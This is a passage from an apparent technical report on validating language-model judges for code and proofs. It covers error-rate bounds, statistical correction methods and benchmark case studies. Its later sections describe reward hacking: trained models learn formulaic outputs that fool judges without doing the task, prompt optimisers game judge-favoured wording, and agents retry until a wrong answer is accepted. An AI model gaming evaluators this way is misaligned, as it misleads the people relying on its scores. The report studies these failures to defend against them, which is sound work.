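This also weakens the case for an index. *Certifying the Judge* offers it as a way to avoid fresh human ratings, but a team that has kept its rated files can compare a new judge's scores with the old ratings. If it does this for dozens of prompts, it will end up with one that happens to suit those files, so it should hold some of them back. The index would save labour where no ratings exist yet, for example with a new kind of program or files from a new coding agent. To find out whether it works there, someone would have to compute the index first, then collect ratings and compare the two. Neither workshop abstract reports such an experiment.

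### A bad judge that passes every test

Consider a program that counts how many of the gold theorem statements appear word for word in the candidate file:

s(c, g) = 5 × (gold statements copied exactly in c) / (gold statements in g)

An exact copy of the gold `myMax` file, with its two theorems, scores 5, so the counting program passes the identity test. The score falls to 2.5 if the tester either deletes one theorem or makes its statement false. Repeated runs give the same score, and the program has no prompt to reword. The edit-distance program of the previous section also passed when every test started from the gold file, but only if the tester accepted a very small drop in the score. The counting program's score drops by half the scale, so requiring more than a very small drop would not make it fail.

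Yet it is inaccurate in both directions. A candidate that states commutativity with the two sides swapped, as `myMax b a = myMax a b`, gets no credit for it. The three-theorem candidate from the earlier sections scores 0 but should score 5.

The program also accepts files that it should reject. Suppose a candidate contains this definition, followed by exact copies of both gold theorems:

```
def myMax (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
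  if a ≤ b then a else b
```

This is the function with swapped branches from the previous section. Both theorems still hold for it, so Lean would accept complete proofs of them, but they now describe the minimum. The counting program gives the file a 5. If the pass mark is 4, the program's false-reject rate is 100% on correct files with their own wording, and its false-accept rate is 100% on files with copied theorems and a redefined function.

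Early drafts of VeriBench's score included a measure of how many tests the agent's file shared with the gold file. Miranda and colleagues removed it because two valid test suites need not contain the same tests.

The published correlation depends heavily on which judges are in the pool, as adding the counting program to the original eight shows. Coding agents in VeriBench never see the gold file, so they would rarely reproduce its theorems exactly, and the program would give nearly every real candidate a 0. Suppose it therefore ranked last by human alignment but first in the trust index. The other eight judges would each move down one place in the index, and Σd² would rise from 14 to 14 + 8 + 64 = 86. The correlation would fall from about 0.83 for eight judges to 1 − 6 × 86/720, or about 0.28, for nine.

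The original correlation can still be genuine. Language models that misread Lean probably tend to overlook deleted theorems and false statements, so tests for those two problems separate good models from bad ones. The counting program fails in a different way, which the tests were not written to detect. A high trust index is therefore evidence about a new judge only to the extent that it is likely to fail in the same ways as the judges in the pool. That is a reasonable assumption for another prompted language model, but a poor one for a judge whose developer trained it on edited gold files or adjusted its prompt until the index went up, because such a judge may have learned to spot the edits and little else.

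### What happened to VeriBench's judge

Comparing a judge's scores directly with human ratings avoids this problem, but a single correlation can still mislead. For example, Miranda and colleagues published several versions of this comparison for VeriBench, including one that failed.

The five human raters had scored 75 candidate files, three for each of 25 tasks. The judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored each file three times on the same rubric. In the May 2026 version, Miranda and colleagues gave a Pearson correlation of 0.70 as their main result. (Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores, while Spearman's uses only their order.) The judge's original scores had reached only 0.52. The higher figure came after isotonic remapping, which uses some of the human ratings to learn how to convert judge scores into human ones without reversing the order of any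 two scores. Miranda and colleagues learned the conversion on one group of tasks and measured the correlation on others, which rightly avoids testing a judge on its own training data.

By July they could no longer reproduce the result. The files needed to rerun the original scorer were missing, and a new run with GPT-5.3-Codex gave the figures in the last two rows:

| Version and scores | Pearson | Spearman |
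|---|---|---|
| May, original scores | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| May, remapped | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| July, original scores | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| July, remapped | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The two results for original scores are compatible, since with 75 items the interval around 0.61 is roughly 0.45 to 0.74. The two results for remapped scores are incompatible, since the May interval was 0.56 to 0.80 and the same calculation for 0.21 gives about −0.02 to 0.42. Miranda and colleagues report this as a negative result and no longer use the remapped figure as their headline result.

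Remapping lowered the rank correlation in both versions. This can happen even though each conversion preserves order, because each group of tasks gets its own conversion, learned from the other tasks, and a file in one group can move ahead of a file in another. The conversion also tends to be a step function that gives many files the same score. Because there are only 25 tasks to learn from, the steps depend heavily on which tasks fall into which group.

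An average correlation of 0.50 between two human raters puts the 0.61 in perspective. If every pair of raters correlated at exactly 0.50, one rater's scores would correlate with the average of four others at

√4 × 0.50 / √(1 + 3 × 0.50) ≈ 0.63

so the judge followed the average rating about as well as a single human rater would. It did worse on order. The raters' average rank correlation was 0.41, for which the same formula gives about 0.55, and the judge reached 0.38. Miranda and colleagues conclude that the judge is better at matching the scale of human scores than at ranking files. For a benchmark that exists to rank coding agents, this is the less useful of the two abilities.

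The same appendix also contains higher figures that are easy to quote by mistake. Averaging the scores within each task before comparing them raises the correlation to about 0.85, because averaging removes noise. That correlation measures how well the judge scores groups of three files, and is weak evidence of how well it scores a single file. Stephan (2025) found a similar gap in language-model judges, which consistently identified the model that was better on average but largely failed when used to improve task performance.

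A correlation of 0.96 for the three stricter raters is harder to explain. Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly any independent judge's scores can correlate with them. For a judge to reach 0.96 against the average of three raters, each pair of raters would have to correlate at about 0.81, far above the general average of 0.50. These three may have agreed that well, but Miranda and colleagues report no separate correlations for them. They treat the figure as a subset analysis, and a buyer should give it no weight.

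None of these figures describes the judge that produced VeriBench's published scores. That judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a different model from the tested judge and used a different rubric. Both versions of the paper acknowledge the difference, but neither reports a correlation between Sonnet's scores and the human ratings. Sonnet 4.6 also ran one of the coding agents under evaluation, and Miranda and colleagues say they cannot rule out that judging its own output affected its scores.

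The shorter accounts omit this. In one workshop abstract, Miranda and colleagues describe the low coverage scores as "corroborated by" a judge calibrated against five human raters, with r = 0.70 and p < 10⁻¹¹. In another, they use the word "validated". The tiny p-value only rules out a correlation of zero. Running the Sonnet judge on the 75 rated files would take 225 calls at three per file, a small expense beside the human labelling. It would have directly tested the Sonnet judge's agreement with the raters, which can be inferred only by analogy from the Codex runs.

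### New judges, new authors and other kinds of error

Replacing one judge with another changes the scores even if the outputs stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. Among the Qwen3 models, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the 4-billion-parameter model improved robustly on the next smaller one. No release in MiniMax's M2 series improved robustly on the one before it. Stronger judges were less biased towards longer answers and answers in a particular position, but some bias remained. A newer or larger judge therefore needs its own validation, even if another judge from the same developer has already passed.

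The outputs may also change while the judge stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this with mathematics problems that have known answers. They sorted nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one in both orders of presentation. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges for each group, by training each of three base models in three ways.

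All nine judges trained on the weak models' solutions did worse on the strong models' solutions, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining on solutions from the strong group improved every judge's accuracy on that group, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so some of the loss came from out-of-date training data. Judges transferred more easily from strong models to weak ones. On the weak models' solutions, judges trained on the strong group scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on the weak group. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions not seen in training.

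These losses are modest, and Singh and colleagues studied fine-tuned judges, whereas VeriBench only prompts its judges. The losses still matter to anyone who validates a judge once and then keeps using it. The rated files in VeriBench come from Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5 models, and the next coding agent may make subtler mistakes. It is sensible to label a small new sample whenever the agent under evaluation changes, even if the judge stays the same.

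Accuracy also varies between kinds of error, which an overall figure doesn't show. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, all from 2025 or earlier, on six benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. They split accuracy into eight conditions. Four concern the error in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim, or a missing qualification. Three test whether the judge still chooses correctly when the style, length or order changes. The last tests whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict.

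Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, on 245 items that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong, but its accuracy on omissions was only 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall (80.5%) but more accurate on omissions (70.5%). Choosing items by the judges' mistakes could distort the comparison, so Li and colleagues also used 139 difficult items constructed without reference to those mistakes. On these items, the two judges most sensitive to omissions were both among the bottom three overall.

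This seems to conflict with *Certifying the Judge*, where the deletion test, which checks for omissions, best predicted agreement with people, but the two tasks have different grading criteria. If the Lean raters scored coverage, a missing theorem was the main fault they were looking for, and the judge had a gold file to check against. In the answers that Li and colleagues used, an omission was one fault among several, and the judge had no reference answer to help find it. The best predictor of human agreement probably depends on what the human raters grade, so the deletion test may not be the best predictor for a team that grades something other than coverage.

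When Li and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different model writing the flawed answers, the judges' accuracies changed, but their ranking stayed much the same for invented facts, reversed logic, overclaims and changes of position, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. For changes of position, the ranking was also fairly stable across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, although results on this condition worsened most, on average, when the judges faced items designed to exploit their biases. A team may therefore be justified in using someone else's ranking of judges as a first guide, provided that the comparison covers the kind of error the team cares about. It has much less reason to rely on the accuracy figures, and needs labels from its own files to estimate those.

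## Bounding a judge's error rate with human labels

As the first section showed, a judge that rejects all of 299 randomly drawn wrong outputs has, with 95% confidence, a false-accept rate of at most 1%. For a sample of any other size n, the upper limit is the false-accept rate p at which the chance of such a perfect result falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% means that a team applying the method to many samples would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The limit is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives limits of about 3% for 100 wrong outputs, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000.

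If the judge accepts some of the wrong outputs, the limit is the value of p at which the probability of seeing that many false accepts or fewer is 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for 300 wrong outputs it gives:

| False accepts among 300 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 13.3% |

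The same calculation bounds the false-reject rate when applied to outputs that people labelled correct. Injecting bugs into correct programs produces 300 wrong outputs with less effort, but the bound then applies to injected bugs, which may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

### Correcting a pass rate

A team that knows both error rates can also work out how many outputs are really correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and it passes 80% of what a coding agent writes. If θ is the share of programs that are correct, then

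0.80 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ), so θ = (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.857

so about 86% of the programs are correct. Out of 1,000 programs, the judge would accept 771 of the 857 correct ones and 29 of the 143 wrong ones, which makes 800.

Dividing by 0.70 magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the judge really accepted only 85% of correct programs, the answer would be 92% instead of 86%. If it accepted 30% of wrong programs instead of 20%, the answer would be 83%. The formula gives more than 100% when the judge's pass rate on the agent's programs is higher than its estimated pass rate on correct programs. That is a sign that the error rates came from too small a sample or from different kinds of program.

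Uncorrected pass rates can also put agents in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of outputs can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 90% agreement, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their scores differ by more than 20 points. For a worst case, suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so it ranks the best model last. The correction removes this bias only if the team measures the judge's error rates separately for each model.

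### How the base rate changes what acceptance means

In the first section's example, the share of accepted programs that were correct fell to about half on harder tasks. It can fall much further when correct candidates are rarer. For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 180 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted outputs are correct. If only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 correct outputs and about 50 wrong ones, so only 15% are correct.

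Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. Base rates as low as one in a hundred can arise when an agent makes many attempts at a hard problem and the judge has to find one that works. For 95% of accepted outputs to be correct in that setting, the false-accept rate would have to be below about 0.05%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would require the judge to reject more than 6,000 wrong outputs without accepting any.

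A team can also sample the accepted outputs directly. If people check 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find them all correct, then at most about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, with 95% confidence. Every label contributes to this bound, whereas a bound on the false-accept rate uses only the labels on wrong outputs. However, this bound depends on the current base rate of wrong outputs, so it may not hold for a harder set of tasks, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

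### Certifying a model with a few labels and many verdicts

A buyer may only need to know whether an agent's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* presents a hypothesis test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts. The test is meant to keep the probability of certifying an agent that doesn't meet the limit at a chosen level, such as 5%. The paper counts a rejection as a "positive", so its false positive rate is this report's false-reject rate, and its true positive rate is 1 minus the false-accept rate.

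Let A be the false-accept rate, R the false-reject rate and L the limit, here 25%. For the judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, the test might go as follows:

1. People label 200 random programs and find 170 correct and 30 wrong. The judge grades the same programs, rejects 17 of the correct ones and accepts 6 of the wrong ones. The estimates are R = 10% and A = 20%.
2. The tester converts the limit on failures into a limit on rejections. If the agent failed exactly 25% of the time, the judge would reject a share L′ = R + (1 − A − R)L = 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.275.
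3. The judge grades N = 10,000 more programs, which nobody labels, and rejects 20% of them.
4. The tester lowers the limit to allow for sampling error. With n_w wrong and n_c correct programs in the labelled set, the cutoff is

   L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/N + L²A(1 − A)/n_w + (1 − L)²R(1 − R)/n_c )

   which comes to 0.275 − 0.042 = 0.233.
5. The judge's rejection rate of 0.20 is below 0.233, so the tester certifies the agent.

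The three terms under the root are the variances from the judge's 10,000 verdicts, the estimate of A and the estimate of R. The first makes up only 3% of the total, so having the judge grade another million programs would barely move the cutoff. If the tester knew A and R exactly, the cutoff would rise to 0.268. An agent could then pass with an estimated failure rate just under 24%, whereas the practical test requires one below 19%. *Noisy but Valid* calls this difference the oracle gap.

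In this example, the judge does not help at all. A tester who ignored it and used only the 200 human labels would certify any agent that failed on less than 20% of them, which is slightly easier than the 19% above. The paper derives a condition for when the judge is worth using. If F is the agent's true failure rate and the samples are large, the test with the judge is more likely than the test without it to certify a good agent if and only if

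(1 − A − R)² > [ L²A(1 − A)/F + (1 − L)²R(1 − R)/(1 − F) ] / [ F(1 − F) ]

With F at 14.3%, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 1.05, so the tester should drop the judge. If the judge's false-accept rate were 5% instead of 20%, the sides would be 0.72 and 0.65, and the judge would be barely worth using.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the finite-sample control of false certification claimed in the abstract. It bounds the probability of false certification by the chosen level plus terms that shrink in inverse proportion to the square roots of the sample sizes, with unspecified constants. The test relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when errors are rare. Suppose the judge had rejected all 30 wrong programs. The estimate of A and its variance term would both be zero, so the test would be calculated as if the judge never accepted a wrong program. The exact bound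 shows that 30 rejections are compatible with a false-accept rate of up to 9.5%. The paper acknowledges the problem with rare events and suggests Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, the test kept false certifications at about 5%. It beat using human labels alone when the judge was good, as the theory predicts. None of the experiments involved code.

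### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, uses the same data to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it:

estimated share correct = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

In the example above, the judge passes 80% of the 10,000 unlabelled programs. On the 200 labelled programs, people pass 85% and the judge passes 79.5%. The estimate is 0.80 + 0.85 − 0.795 = 0.855. If the labelled and unlabelled programs come from the same source, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's bias appears in both of its pass rates and cancels out.

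A bad judge can still make the estimate noisy. The variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n

where n is the number of labelled outputs and each verdict counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When N is large, only the second term matters, and if the judge often disagrees with people, it can exceed the variance of the human labels alone. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human pass rate. With the best weight, the judge never makes the result less precise than human labels alone.

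For the judge in the example, with 200 human labels and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | 3.2 points | 120 |
| Human labels alone | 2.5 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 2.4 points | 221 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 2.0 points | 320 |

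The corrected pass rate does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores that people found 170 of the 200 programs correct, which is also good evidence. The weighted method uses both kinds of evidence. The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* are consistent with this, since prediction-powered tests were usually better at recognising good models. The paper defends its own test because separate error rates show what is wrong with a judge. A team can report the two error rates and still use the weighted method for the estimate.

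### Why a judge may save only half the labels

Dorner and colleagues show that no cleverer formula would do much better. When both people and the judge give pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than the prediction-powered one with the best weight. The judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so the factor is 1.6 and 200 labels do the work of 320.

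Their main theorem states that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor therefore at most 2, under these conditions:

- Human and judge verdicts are both binary.
- The labelled outputs are a uniform random sample, and the outputs with only a judge's verdict are independent draws from the same population.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the particular prompt.
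- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the share the model gets right.

The last condition formalizes "the judge is no better than the model it grades". It is easier to check by comparing the judge with a program that accepts everything. That program agrees with people exactly as often as the model is right, so the condition holds when the judge agrees with people no more often than the program does. Swapping the two labels changes neither the agreement nor the correlation, so the limit also applies to a model that is usually wrong, if the judge agrees with people no more often than a program that rejects everything.

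Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right. The most useful judge with exactly 90% agreement rejects all 100 wrong outputs. Its 100 disagreements with people are all correct outputs that it rejects, so half of its 200 rejections are mistakes. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8.

A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a program passes its outputs at random with probability 0.95. The program agrees with people on 90.5% of outputs, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and its average pass rate is exactly right. But its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are correct, so the factor is 1.

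Dorner and colleagues measured the largest possible factor on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With binary verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below 2. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict consistently raised the factor, but it still stayed below 2 for models about as good as the judge. A version of the theorem for prediction-powered inference covers this case too. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The theorem doesn't depend on the models' age, but a newer judge may not meet its last condition.

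Larger savings require a judge that is much more reliable than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the limit on the reduction in human labels becomes a factor of 2/ε. Cutting human labels to a tenth would require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That may be realistic when checking an output is much easier than producing it, or when the model under evaluation is a cheap older one. It is hardest for the newest models, whose error rates nobody knows yet.

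### A test without labels

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes to do without labels altogether. The method borrows from interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks random questions that someone without the claimed knowledge would eventually get wrong. It assumes that the correct label depends only on a known rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and on a rule that combines the answers. For the `myMax` file, the criteria might be whether a candidate's theorems imply commutativity and whether they imply idempotence, and the rule might be to pass only candidates that satisfy both.

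For each item, the protocol runs for up to r rounds:

1. The evaluator produces a new item that is supposed to be similar to the original, along with a proposed label.
2. The verifier picks one of two checks at random. One is whether every relevant part of the original has a counterpart in the new item that gives the same answers to the criteria. The other is whether the two items as a whole give the same list of answers.
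3. If the check fails, the protocol stops and records a failure. If the evaluator passes all r rounds, it records a success.

According to the abstract, the method accepts an evaluator that knows the labels with probability at least 1 − (1/4)^r after r rounds. In the appendix's proof, however, such an evaluator always passes, and (1/4)^r is the probability that an evaluator without this knowledge goes undetected, which is 1.6% after three rounds. That figure is also doubtful, because the proof considers a cheating evaluator that can prepare for only one of the two checks. Each check comes up half the time, so this evaluator should survive a round with probability 1/2, and it would take six rounds to reduce the risk to 1.6%.

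A more serious problem is that neither check, as de Wynter states them, uses the proposed label. A program could take any candidate for `myMax`, rename the variables `a` and `b` to `x` and `y`, and pass every round without determining whether the candidate covered anything, because renaming changes none of the answers. The verifier also has to apply the criteria correctly to both items, so someone who had such a verifier and knew the combining rule could compute the labels directly.

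The experiments confirm that success in the protocol is different from accuracy. On a task with strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree passed the protocol on 100% of items, although only 62.2% of its labels were correct. OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81.3%, and 99.8% of its labels were correct. Choosing by success rate would have selected the much less accurate of the two.

The protocol was better at detecting an evaluator using the wrong rubric. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. It passed on about 87% of items with the right rubric and about 1% in the mismatched setting. The protocol could therefore be added to the behavioural tests described earlier, but it does not bound a judge's error rate. The experiment also needed some labels, which de Wynter used beforehand to choose the prompts.

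### Choosing which outputs people check

Teams can also need fewer human labels if they use them where they are most informative. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy called SCALE for deciding between two possible values of a proportion, such as whether 10% or 20% of an agent's programs are wrong. The tester fixes the number of programs in advance, then goes through them one at a time, using SCALE to decide whether to consult a person, the judge, or the judge first and then possibly a person.

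SCALE keeps a running total of the evidence. Each result adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the 20% hypothesis to its probability under the 10% hypothesis. If a person finds a program wrong, the total rises by ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.69, and if a person finds it correct, the total falls by 0.12. Verdicts from a judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of program move the total less, by +0.21 for a rejection and −0.08 for an acceptance. Testing stops when the total reaches a boundary, which is at about ±5.3 for error probabilities of 1% with half of that allowance held in reserve. If the programs run out first, SCALE uses the reserved half for a conventional test of fixed size.

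The policy also accounts for human checks providing more evidence after some verdicts than after others. With the same judge, the formulas of Ham and colleagues imply that checking a rejected program yields, on average, five to seven times as much evidence as checking an accepted one, because an accepted program is very probably correct, while it is quite uncertain whether a rejected program is wrong.

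In simulations with this judge, obtaining a program and running the judge each cost 1 unit, and a human label cost between 2 and 50. SCALE cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of two simpler policies, which used only people or only the judge. With a human label at 10 units and stricter limits on error, the saving reached 39%. When human labels were very cheap or very expensive, SCALE behaved much like one of the simpler policies and saved little.

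Unlike the test in *Noisy but Valid*, SCALE has an error guarantee that holds exactly at any sample size. The guarantee requires independent programs, human labels that are always right, and a judge whose error rates the tester already knows. Ham and colleagues also give a version that estimates the error rates from a pilot sample labelled by both humans and the judge, so a random labelled sample is still needed. Selective checking cannot replace that sample, because if people mostly check what the judge rejects, they will find its false rejects but almost none of its false accepts. A team that checks outputs selectively should also have people check a random share of the accepted ones.

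### When a bound stops holding

These calculations all assume that future inputs resemble the sample. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of programs with ordinary bugs and 20% of programs that misread the specification. If misreadings make up 5% of the wrong programs in the sample, the overall false-accept rate is just under 2%. If a new coding agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so that misreadings make up 40% of its wrong programs, the rate rises to 8.6%. A team can guard against this by bounding the rate for each kind of error separately, but then each kind needs its own 300 wrong outputs to get a 1% bound.

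The sampled outputs must also be independent. If 300 wrong programs come from 25 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, the judge may give every attempt at a task the same verdict. In the extreme case, the sample amounts to 25 independent trials, and finding no false accepts bounds the false-accept rate at 11% instead of 1%. Labeling one attempt at each of 300 tasks is therefore better than labeling many attempts at a few tasks.

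Wrong labels can distort the bound in either direction. If reviewers mistakenly label some correct programs wrong, a judge that rightly accepts them appears to make false accepts, and the bound is too high. Labeling wrong programs correct is more dangerous, especially if the reviewers and the judge overlook the same bugs. Suppose a judge accepts 6 of 300 wrong programs, and reviewers miss exactly those six. The labeled data then contain 294 wrong programs, all of which the judge rejected, and the calculated bound is 1.0% although the judge accepted 2% of the wrong programs. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a second review of programs that both the judge and the first reviewer accepted might.

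The team has to choose the judge before looking at the labels and then keep it fixed. If 20 judges each had a true false-accept rate of 1% and made independent errors, there would be a 63% chance that at least one rejected all 300 wrong outputs. Picking that judge and quoting the 1% limit would overstate the evidence. *Noisy but Valid* requires either separate data for choosing the judge or a correction for the number of judges compared. With 20 judges, the simplest correction divides the 5% in the calculation by 20, giving 0.25%, which doubles the limit to 2%.

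After a change to the judge's model or prompt, a small fresh sample of wrong outputs can catch a serious decline. If the false-accept rate has risen to 10%, the judge has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of 29 randomly drawn wrong outputs. This works only if the outputs are produced independently of the judge's weaknesses, which is no longer true once a generator adapts to the judge.

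## Failures that no list of tests contains

An agent can submit any text, and nearly everything it could submit lies outside the inputs that someone thought of for a behavioural test or sampled for an error bound. Suppose a judge rejects every wrong program except those with one unusual kind of bug, which make up one in a thousand of the wrong programs an agent ordinarily writes. A random sample of 299 wrong programs has about a 74% chance (0.999²⁹⁹) of containing none of them. Such a sample would give a 1% limit on the false-accept rate, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1%. But if the agent began to write that bug every time it failed, all of its wrong programs would pass.

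A tester who notices the bug can add a test for it, but other bugs may remain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues from 2022 about when a proxy for a true measure of quality, such as a judge's score, is hackable. A proxy is hackable if some change in a model's behaviour raises the model's average proxy score while lowering its true quality. When behaviour can vary continuously, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviours exactly as the true measure does, and trivial ones that rank them all equal.

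With any judge that reliably misses some bug, the pass rate can rise while the share of correct programs falls. For example, if half of an agent's programs are correct and the other half have ordinary bugs that the judge catches, the pass rate is 50%. If the agent then changes so that 40% of its programs are correct and 60% contain a bug the judge always misses, the pass rate rises to 100%.

The second theorem shows that when a model has only a finite list of possible behaviours, an unhackable proxy can exist without matching the true measure exactly. Neither theorem shows whether a generator will find a harmful change or how much harm that change would do, so those questions need experiments.

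### Retrying until the judge accepts

As the first section showed, a generator can get a wrong output accepted by trying again after every rejection. If the evaluator has a false-accept rate of 5% and its errors are independent, a generator that makes 50 attempts at a task it cannot solve has about a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong output accepted.

Retrying also helps on tasks the generator can solve, so there is a trade-off. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks. It cannot solve 400, and on each of the other 600 it has a 30% chance of success per attempt. The judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first acceptance.

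| Maximum attempts per task | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 41 | 80% |
| 7 | 490 | 184 | 73% |
| 50 | 531 | 438 | 55% |

If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is seven attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, similarly found that the best number of attempts on coding problems checked by unit tests was often below ten, because beyond that number the harm from false accepts outweighed the gain from further tries. They also argue that resampling cannot reduce the probability that an accepted output is wrong, so no amount of computation can raise a weak model's accuracy past a certain point.

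The number of attempts an output took to pass is evidence of whether it is correct. In the example, an output that passes on the first attempt is correct 80% of the time, but one that first passes on the tenth is correct only 31% of the time, because most of the tasks without a pass by then are unsolvable. A team that lets an agent retry should therefore record the attempts and have people check a sample of the final outputs from the whole process.

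Real errors are rarely independent, so the 92% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. If a judge accepted every wrong answer to 5% of the unsolvable tasks and none to the rest, 50 attempts at a task would be no more likely than one to get a wrong answer accepted. The true figure depends on how much the attempts differ.

### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score determines how the model changes, so training moves the model towards whatever the judge rewards. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

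In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this with general instructions, not code. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges on its ratings, then used those judges to supply the rewards for training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first.

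When the judge scored outputs directly, without reasoning first, the trained models' rewards rose but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models had learned a formula that avoided the task and still earned high scores. The formula also earned high scores from GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above several frontier models of 2025.

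After fine-tuning, the reasoning and direct judges differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, yet they had very different effects in training. Agreement on existing outputs therefore did not predict what would happen once a model optimised against the judge. Liu and colleagues had seen models produce outputs aimed at the judge in preliminary runs and had added a rule and formatting safeguards against them, but these did not stop what the final models learned to do.

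Optimising a prompt can have the same effect without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, in which one language model rewrites another's prompt to raise its score. In one case, the rewriting model changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. In another, wrong labels marked an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, so the rewriting model deleted the tax rules from the prompt and the agent lost that skill. In a one-off evaluation, each wrong label would have affected the result for only one item.

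How often training leads to reward hacking remains uncertain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates on a tool-use benchmark of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning. This suggests that such tuning can increase reward hacking, but it is one comparison in one family of models. The survey also warns against pooling such rates, because exploiting a judge, exploiting visible tests and tampering with the test environment are different behaviours.

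### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge provides an independent check only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. If the generator and the judge both misread the same part of a specification, the judge will approve the error, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

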